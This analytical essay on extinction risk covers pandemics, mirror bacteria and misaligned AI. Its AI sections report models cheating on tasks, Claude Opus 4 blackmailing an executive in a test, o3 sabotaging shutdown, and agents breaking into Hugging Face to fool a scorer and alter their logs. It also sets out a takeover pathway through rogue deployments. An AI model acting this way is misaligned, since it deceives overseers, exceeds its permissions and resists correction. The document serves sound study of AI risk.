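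Lethality limits a disease's spread by shortening the time people are infectious, so a deadly disease can still spread widely if people pass it on long before it kills them. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but takes about ten years to do so. Insects or dirty water can also carry a disease from people too ill to move. The clearest exceptions are diseases that infect several species, because more common hosts can keep the disease circulating while a rare one dies out. A fungus that attacks amphibians has probably wiped out about 90 species since the mid-20th century. However, a 2006 review by Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty found that disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of known extinctions since 1500.

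People also differ in how well they resist infection, and some of these differences exist before a disease appears. About 1% of people of northern European descent inherit strong resistance to most strains of HIV. Such variation helped Australia's rabbits after the government released a virus in 1950 that at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. The survivors bred, and within a few years the rabbits were more resistant and the virus was milder.

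Isolation protected some people from the 1918 influenza pandemic. A ship brought the disease to Western Samoa, where it killed roughly a fifth of the population. The governor of American Samoa, less than 100 miles away, imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of it. A few isolated communities would be enough to prevent human extinction, provided that they could feed themselves and the disease never reached them.

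### What deliberate design could change

Ord fears engineered pandemics mainly because a designer could select for lethality, which evolution does not do. Past infections, existing vaccines and the usual trade-off between lethality and spread might then give little protection.

Engineered pathogens would still face other limits. Nobody could test an extinction-level disease on a human population in advance, so its makers would have to guess how it would behave. Once it was spreading, evolution would favour variants that spread better, whether or not they killed. People would differ in their resistance, live far apart and isolate themselves to avoid infection. A designer could therefore make a pandemic much worse than any in history without coming close to killing everyone. For this reason, many researchers are more confident that engineered pandemics threaten civilisation than that they threaten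 human survival.

### Past weapons programmes and attacks

States have had far more success with biological weapons than terrorists have, but neither has started a pandemic with one. Japan's Unit 731 spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War and killed many thousands of people, although some of its attacks infected Japanese troops. The Soviet Union had a much larger programme but never used its weapons against an enemy. Because neither government wanted to kill its own people, their programmes provide little evidence of what a state could achieve if it ignored the danger to itself.

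Terrorist groups have mostly failed to kill people with biological weapons. Followers of the guru Rajneesh gave 751 people food poisoning in Oregon in 1984, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and members with scientific training, and its leader predicted the end of the world. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s without killing anyone, then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biologists made basic mistakes and, because they worked in secret, could not easily ask outsiders for help. By contrast, the FBI concluded that a scientist at the US government's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

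The main obstacle to engineering a pandemic has been lack of skill, and the few people who had the skill rarely wanted to cause mass death. This is reassuring only while the skill stays scarce. Serious attempts have also been too rare to show how often one would succeed today.

People could cause a pandemic without intending to. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world but was mild compared with the 1918 pandemic.

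### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about the risks of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things use only one of the two. For example, proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all of them at once, but the 38 scientists think that researchers might eventually build one.

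Adamala and colleagues are concerned that mirror bacteria might go unnoticed in people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through soil and water like an invasive species. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of its members were sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria.

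If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, several of the usual limits on a pandemic would fail together. People who escaped the first wave would remain exposed, because the bacteria would live in the environment as well as in other people. Living in a remote place would offer less protection, and damage to crops and livestock could starve people who never fell ill. Killing a host would not stop the bacteria from spreading if they could grow outside it. This would make mirror bacteria a more plausible direct extinction threat than most engineered diseases, although infecting a substantial fraction of species is still far from killing every human being.

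The evidence consists of experiments with mirror molecules and reasoning from general biology. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), a commentary, calls many of the risks extrapolations that nobody could confirm without building the organism. Mirror bacteria would find fewer nutrients they could use. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says British government advisers have pointed out that a reversed structure might help bacteria evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways they infect cells. These doubts lower the probability of disaster, but they do not make the experiment worth trying. Adamala and colleagues found few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways. For example, scientists could make mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell.

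Nobody is close to building a mirror-image cell. Adamala and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a decade and large investments, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, an online magazine. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell-like structure from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was neither alive nor mirror-image, but The Straits Times concludes that there may be less time to act than scientists first believed.

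Institutions have responded quickly to the danger from mirror organisms, even though it is far in the future. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (2026) described the risks from self-replicating mirror organisms as "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium. In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists them under "dangerous gain-of-function research", the policy's term for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. According to another footnote, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. The ban also does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new agents, unless it involves countries or organisations that the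 government considers a concern.

No binding global ban on mirror life exists. Scientists disagree about where research should stop, since the same techniques lead towards both useful mirror molecules and mirror cells. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention has to succeed before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They want the United States to work with China above all, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. Hostility between the two countries would make cooperation harder, so geopolitical tension could increase a direct extinction threat even without a war.

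### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

AI might make laboratory skill less scarce. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

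Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result does not show that AI makes no difference.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, so if 66 novices in 1,000 could complete it with the internet, about 87 could with AI. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. AI most plausibly gives a modest benefit, though the data do not exclude a small disadvantage.

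In some ways the tasks were easier than they would be in practice. The team provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had only eight weeks, no colleagues to consult and four hours of training in using AI. The models often gave wrong answers, which novices struggled to recognise, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

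Experts might benefit much more, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues cite other studies in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers, but their own trial did not include any. The trial is also out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for its last two weeks, and developers have since released stronger general models and tools built for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

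### Developers' own tests

AI companies have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people who have basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of independent experts, found that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

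"Could not rule out" means that evidence is missing, and these companies mostly test what people or models can write. In one of Anthropic's tests, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high on a written plan as people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in the laboratory. They cite reports from 2026 by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that models do well on tests of knowledge, but argue that such results may exaggerate how much AI helps with laboratory work. A written plan still matters to an expert who already has the practical skills.

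Developers also have a stake in the results, because reassuring findings make a model easier to release and frightening ones draw attention to its capabilities. Independent laboratory trials with newer models and trained biologists would be much better evidence.

### Could an attacker kill everyone?

RAND researchers examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate in their 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to the technology news site The Sociable, they concluded that none of these could plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to cause it, and that even then the attacker would face major constraints. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer made the case to a wider audience in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

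Sceptics can point to the difficulty of production, since a small group would have to do in secret what large state programmes never achieved. This is a strong reason to doubt that amateurs could manage it soon, whatever help they get from AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt the threat from a government laboratory, or from an accident in one.

They also doubt that any disease could find the last survivors. The RAND report accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, so the disease alone would not have to kill everyone. But each additional method makes the plan harder to carry out. Scattered survivors could still die out later, as they could after a nuclear war, although people have lived in small, isolated groups for most of their history. (An AI system that used a pathogen for its own ends could go on pursuing the survivors, which makes it a different problem.)

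Countermeasures would take effect more slowly. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete its trials won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A similar delay would be far too long for most people if a much deadlier disease spread as fast as Covid-19. Vaccines might still save those who had avoided infection until then, if enough scientists and factories were still working.

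Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, including themselves and their families, though Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people do. The rarity of this motive, which many people find decisive, offers good protection only while few people have the ability to act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million has the motive, one in 100,000 has the ability, and the two are unrelated. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number with both is 0.08. If AI made ten times as many people able, it would be 0.8. A 1.4-fold increase, like the estimate for a single task in the trial, would raise it to only 0.11.

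Mirror life further weakens the argument from motive. Kalra and colleagues, also at RAND, point out that people might create it because they reject the warnings, believe they can control it, or want a weapon and assume it would remain only that. None of these people would be seeking extinction. Kalra and colleagues describe the result as a global catastrophic risk and do not claim that it would kill everyone. Their analysis still suggests that the 2025 report's conclusion about intent may not hold for every organism biologists could one day build.

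### Detection, protective equipment and refuges

Early detection matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak ten days sooner means acting when there are a tenth as many cases. Searching sewage or samples from travellers for any genetic material that is becoming more common could reveal a disease nobody was looking for. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus for 119 officials, analysts and other experts, and proposed better surveillance and early warning. Detection helps little, though, if governments have no effective response.

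Unlike vaccines, good respirators and cleaner indoor air work even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading. If each case infects five others on average, measures that prevent more than 80% of infections bring that average below one, and the epidemic shrinks. Masks alone would rarely achieve this across a whole population. Stockpiled respirators could protect the much smaller number of people who supply food, water and electricity, preventing many of the deaths that would follow if those services stopped.

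Refuges are the measure most directly aimed at preventing extinction, though they would do little to reduce the death toll. An island that closed its borders in time could keep a population alive even if the disease killed everyone elsewhere. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations for this purpose in 2019 and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. New Zealand later kept Covid-19 out for long periods, although it continued to import goods. A refuge fails if the disease arrives before anyone notices it, so it needs either early detection or residents who are always isolated.

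These defences would be much weaker against mirror bacteria. According to Newsbeast's *Τι είναι η «καθρεφτική ζωή»* (2026), a Greek news report, a team from the universities of Strathclyde and Durham says current methods are unsuited to detecting these bacteria. The team has proposed using fluorescent dyes whose light would distinguish mirror molecules from ordinary ones, but has yet to demonstrate the method. Adamala and colleagues think drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places but could not remove the bacteria from the wild. A refuge would then have to keep out contaminated soil and water as well as infected people, and grow its own food under the same protection, perhaps permanently.

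## Misaligned AI as an extinction threat

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*). It did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Chin (2025) argues in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that most discussion of the danger is vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. The argument about misaligned AI is the best-known attempt at such an account. It does not require anyone to want the catastrophe, unlike the fear that AI will help an attacker make a pathogen.

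### The argument step by step

1. Developers build AI systems that are more capable than people at most tasks, including planning, research and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend.
3. Control of resources helps with almost any goal, so these systems try to gain money, computing power and influence, and to avoid being switched off.
4. People fail to notice or correct this in time.
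5. Everyone dies, either because a system kills people who might interfere with it or because it uses up something they need to live.

A system has a goal, in this sense, if it reliably steers towards some result, even if it has no feelings and hates no one.

The probability of extinction by this route is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If all five are 80% likely, the product is 33%. If all five are 50% likely, it is 3%. Two people who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree tenfold about the result. People can also easily set the later probabilities too low by forgetting the assumption. For example, they may be good at correcting current AI systems, but step 4 is about systems that are already more capable than people and already trying to avoid correction.

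Researchers have measured the growth in AI capabilities and recorded many unintended goals in existing systems. The evidence that AI systems seek resources is mixed. Nobody has been able to test whether people could correct a system more capable than themselves, and the claim that such a system would cause human extinction is conjecture.

### How fast capability is growing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Wiblin calls the resulting graph the most watched measure of AI progress. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this task length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction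 in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point at which METR's tasks stop giving reliable measurements.

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that the length has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 170 hours in about 14 months.

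These tasks have clear answers that a computer can check, and most involve no opponent and nothing physical. Success half the time is also a low standard for a long plan. A plan of ten such tasks, each of which had to succeed at the first attempt, would work about once in 1,000 tries. The trend is good evidence that AI systems will soon outperform people at a lot of computer work, but applying it to politics, war or running a factory is extrapolation.

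### Unintended goals in existing systems

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, not by writing goals into it directly, so it may learn to pursue the score instead of what the score was meant to measure. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten, which suggests that it had not misunderstood the request.

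Newer systems have continued to cheat in this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) often broke rules and acted deceptively when the tasks were hard.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so this figure does not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote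 that the situation seemed real, but in only 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. Tests may therefore miss bad behaviour in models that recognise that they are being tested.

Most of these unintended goals lasted no longer than the task. The extinction argument needs goals that persist and extend far beyond it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far took place in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

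OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice target using one specified weakness. According to the people who built the test, 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and ran their own code on its servers. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and had not intended to release.

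The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

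METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and classified their reasons for joining. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
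| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. At least one refused to take part and a few held back from particular steps, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

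METR also found that at least 20% of the agents wanted to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% succeeded in small tests. They were trying to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs of attempts to hide from people.

The scale of the attack is well established, but the account of the motives is less certain. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had made up the other 5% of the attackers. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could have lied without METR noticing. METR did not check the classifications in the table in detail.

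### Exceeding permission and seeking power

In step 3 of the argument, an AI system seeks power by gathering more resources than its task needs or by resisting correction. Not all misconduct is power-seeking of this kind. An employee who breaks into a locked office to finish a report on time has exceeded her permission, but she is not seeking power unless she also does something like copying the keys so that she can get in whenever she likes.

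The Hugging Face attack clearly exceeded permission. It is harder to say whether the agents sought power. Two-thirds of those in the table wanted infrastructure or credentials, and some wrote about increasing the group's general capabilities. By 13 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI says they later compromised more of its infrastructure. But METR does not know whether or how they used that access, and most of what they gathered served the effort to cheat. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help others. That is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, although a group can seek power while treating its members as expendable, as armies do.

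The theoretical argument that AI systems would seek power is that most goals are easier to achieve with more options. Suppose a system can reach four final outcomes. Being switched off leads to one of them, and staying on leaves the other three open. If the system's goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, there is a three-in-four chance that staying on serves it better. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems apply to systems that always choose the best action for a goal drawn at random. Real systems make mistakes, and training does not pick goals at random, so it might favour goals such as finishing the job and then stopping. Turner has since cautioned against applying the results to trained systems.

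In shutdown experiments, AI models seem to have resisted because they were trying to finish their work, with no separate wish to survive. In 2025 Palisade Research warned models that they would be shut down before they had finished a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven when it was instructed to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

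A system that breaks into a company to pass a test might do something worse to complete a larger task, even if it has no desire for power.

### Whether people could correct it in time

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about three days after the attack began. According to its technical report, OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It then deactivated the research model. People took more than a week to regain control, even though the agents were making little effort to hide.

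Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The July incident arguably meets this definition on a small scale. The 2026 International AI Safety Report considers a much larger loss of control, by humanity as a whole. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report's view is that today's systems are not capable of causing this. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

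The report came out in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. That incident narrows the gap the report described but does not close it. The July agents gained access to real-world systems and kept up joint projects for days, and some passed on their work as their own runs ended. METR describes no attempt to resist shutdown.

METR had already looked for a hidden foothold of this kind, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls a rogue deployment and defines as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the companies' internal agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months. METR did not claim to have found such a deployment.

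Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She describes how the rest might happen:

- Agents establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
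- They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
- The company hands over more and more of its work, including the development of future AI, to systems the group controls.
- Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months. She also worries that the next group may hide better, so there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

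"Halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps may also be much harder than those the agents have managed. The agents would have to keep a common purpose through several generations of models while people who now know what to look for searched for them. One reader of the essay suggested a simpler interpretation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful. This fits the evidence on motives better than a plan to take over does. But Cotra's argument depends on whether later agents could carry out such a plan, even if the July agents never had one.

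People might get only one chance to correct a sufficiently capable system. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, warned that losing control of AI could be irreversible and that researchers did not agree on how to manage such risks. Military or commercial pressure to deploy systems early would leave less time to work out how to manage them.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

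In a 2025 RAND report, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon investigated whether an AI system that wanted to kill everyone could do so through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises how AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, or AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or gain control of the weapons without permission. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are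 also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

RAND's researchers were more worried about pathogens. They thought that a combination of diseases could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. But they also thought the species could recover from a few thousand survivors. The diseases would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity, including people in communities that had cut themselves off, to leave fewer than 4,000 of 8 billion people alive. The AI would therefore have to hunt down survivors, using robots or human helpers, while the power stations and networks it ran on were failing for lack of staff. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

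Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

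Doing this in secret would be extremely difficult. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. To produce 300 million tonnes of gas over 20 years, an AI would need to make 15 million tonnes a year, more than 1,000 times as much. It could store the gas and release it all at the end, but the factories and tanks would be enormous. But it took several years to detect the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and longer to stop it.

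RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four abilities. He calls each scenario immensely challenging but accepts that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development and recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

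The study gives good reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone in a single quick attack with tools that exist today. It is weaker evidence about the total risk. Because the hypothesis contains the word "conclusively", a threat could be quite probable without refuting it. RAND also judged the difficulty of each plan by what people could do, while the argument for extinction concerns systems more capable than people.

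### Loss of control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had studied the wrong sequence of events. It argued that someone who seizes power rarely begins by killing the whole population. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, before the Netherlands surrendered. According to the reply, an AI might gain control partly by manipulating the media, or by stealing money and hiring people. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

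The Dutch example makes this look easier than it would be. The bombing came after the Dutch had fought for several days against an army that was already winning. Germany could then govern the country because it had soldiers and officials there, and it lost control five years later. An AI would need its own equivalent, which might be people who obeyed it or were deceived by it, or robots. RAND has itself warned that a single software update could one day make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

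One reader objected that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the rest, and that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. The Observatory is right on this point, because three of RAND's four conditions would be much easier to meet for an AI that already ruled. It would not have to hide its factories, could search for survivors for decades, and could build the machines it needed to do without people.

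Gaining control would not in itself give an AI a reason to kill everyone. It might find people useful or not worth the effort of killing, or its training might have left it with some concern for them. But extinction could also happen as a side effect. People have wiped out many species by clearing their habitat or introducing rats, without wanting them gone. RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be intentional applies to the three routes it examined, not to a world in which AI-run industry expands for centuries and takes the land and water that people need. There is no evidence on whether that would happen.

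The disagreement is easier to see as two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

If, to use invented numbers, the first is 10% and the second 20%, the risk of extinction is 2%. The other eight of the ten percentage points stand for a future in which people survive without control over it. (The formula leaves out an attack that kills everyone before any takeover, which is the case RAND considered so difficult.)

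AI might also gain control without an attack. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a contributor who also helped write the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose power suddenly or gradually, and then die out. In the gradual version, governments and companies keep replacing workers, officials and soldiers with AI because it does the job better. Institutions that once needed people's work, taxes and loyalty then have less reason to serve them. It is easy to see how this could leave people powerless, but much less clear why they would all die. Many people today have little economic or political power and survive, though usually because someone with more power cares about them.

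### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make one of the strongest cases against the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which it gains only through the access people give it. People can restrict, monitor and withdraw that access, as they do with other dangerous technology. Organisations also take years or decades to adopt new tools for important work, so there should be time to discover a system's faults where they do limited harm.

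AI also depends on people physically. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the mines, factories and power grids that supply them. A system that killed its maintainers would soon stop working. This dependence is probably the best protection against extinction at present, and skill at software alone cannot remove it. It will weaken if robots can maintain factories and power stations, and it offers much less protection against a system that takes control and keeps people working.

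The argument is also very hard to test. The Observatory admits that its scenarios are speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them. A sceptic can fairly object that proponents could explain any failure to find a dangerous system by saying that it was hiding or that the next one will be worse. However, several steps in the argument do lead to predictions. If training reliably produced the intended goals, agents should break fewer rules as they become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, though one extreme incident does not establish a trend.

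Sceptics could reply that the incident was a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI gave a highly persistent model a hacking test, switched off some of its safeguards and failed to separate the agents from one another. Another reader of Cotra's essay asked why the company had not run the test on computers with no outside connection. This would probably have prevented the attack, but it would not work for agents that people buy to handle their email, software and purchases. The restrictions on access that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would make these agents less useful, which gives competing companies a reason to avoid them.

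### Why there is no past frequency

*Extinction of the human species* includes AI among the novel threats from human activity. Nobody has built a misaligned system more capable than humanity, so there are no past cases or years of exposure from which to calculate a frequency. The species' long survival can't be used to estimate the risk either, and the same is true of engineered pathogens.

The years since advanced AI appeared are also weak evidence of how large the risk is. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years without extinction would be compatible with an annual risk as high as 53%, at the usual 95% level. Even this calculation assumes that the AI systems of those years could have caused extinction, which hardly anyone believes.

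People sometimes estimate the risk by comparison instead. It looks high if AI is compared to humans, who have driven many less capable species to extinction, and low if AI is compared to earlier alarming technologies, most of which turned out to be manageable. No rule determines which comparison is right. Records of incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are more directly relevant, but they cannot be converted into a probability either, because AI has never caused an extinction to compare them with. Aviation investigators can work out how many near misses there are for each crash because there have been many crashes.

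## Expert judgement and forecasts

Researchers can ask informed people how probable they think an event is, even if it has never happened. The answer measures someone's confidence, so it is only as good as that person's knowledge and reasoning. Researchers also consult experts when there is plenty of data but studies conflict, as they do on climate and civil war.

People who estimate quickly settle on a first number and adjust it too little, and the ranges they give are usually too narrow. Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements, tries to correct these errors. An interviewer may ask for the most extreme plausible values before the best guess, then ask the expert to explain how that guess could be wrong.

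Forecasting tournaments add a reward for accuracy. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and the lowest score wins. People do best on average under this rule by reporting what they believe. This incentive works badly for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to reward those who predicted it.

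### The 2019 panel on climate and conflict

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, used expert elicitation to find out what researchers on opposing sides agreed on. Three facilitators considered about 65 candidates and invited 12 with a wide range of disciplines and views. Eleven accepted, including Burke and Buhaug, who had argued over African civil wars, and Fearon, who set out the bargaining theory of war. Each expert gave a six- to eight-hour interview. The group then met for two days. The experts could revise their answers afterwards, but they changed little.

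All 11 experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced ranged from 3% to 20%, and everyone's range included 10%. Influence here includes effects much weaker than causing a conflict, such as a drought slightly prolonging a war. When the facilitators asked in what share of conflicts climate had substantially raised the risk, the answers averaged 5% and ranged from 0% to 15%.

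The experts also chose the six most influential causes of conflict from a list of 16. Poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence ranked highest. Climate ranked low for influence but first for uncertainty. The experts thought the four leading causes were not very sensitive to climate. Economic shocks and dependence on natural resources were more sensitive, but mattered much less to conflict overall.

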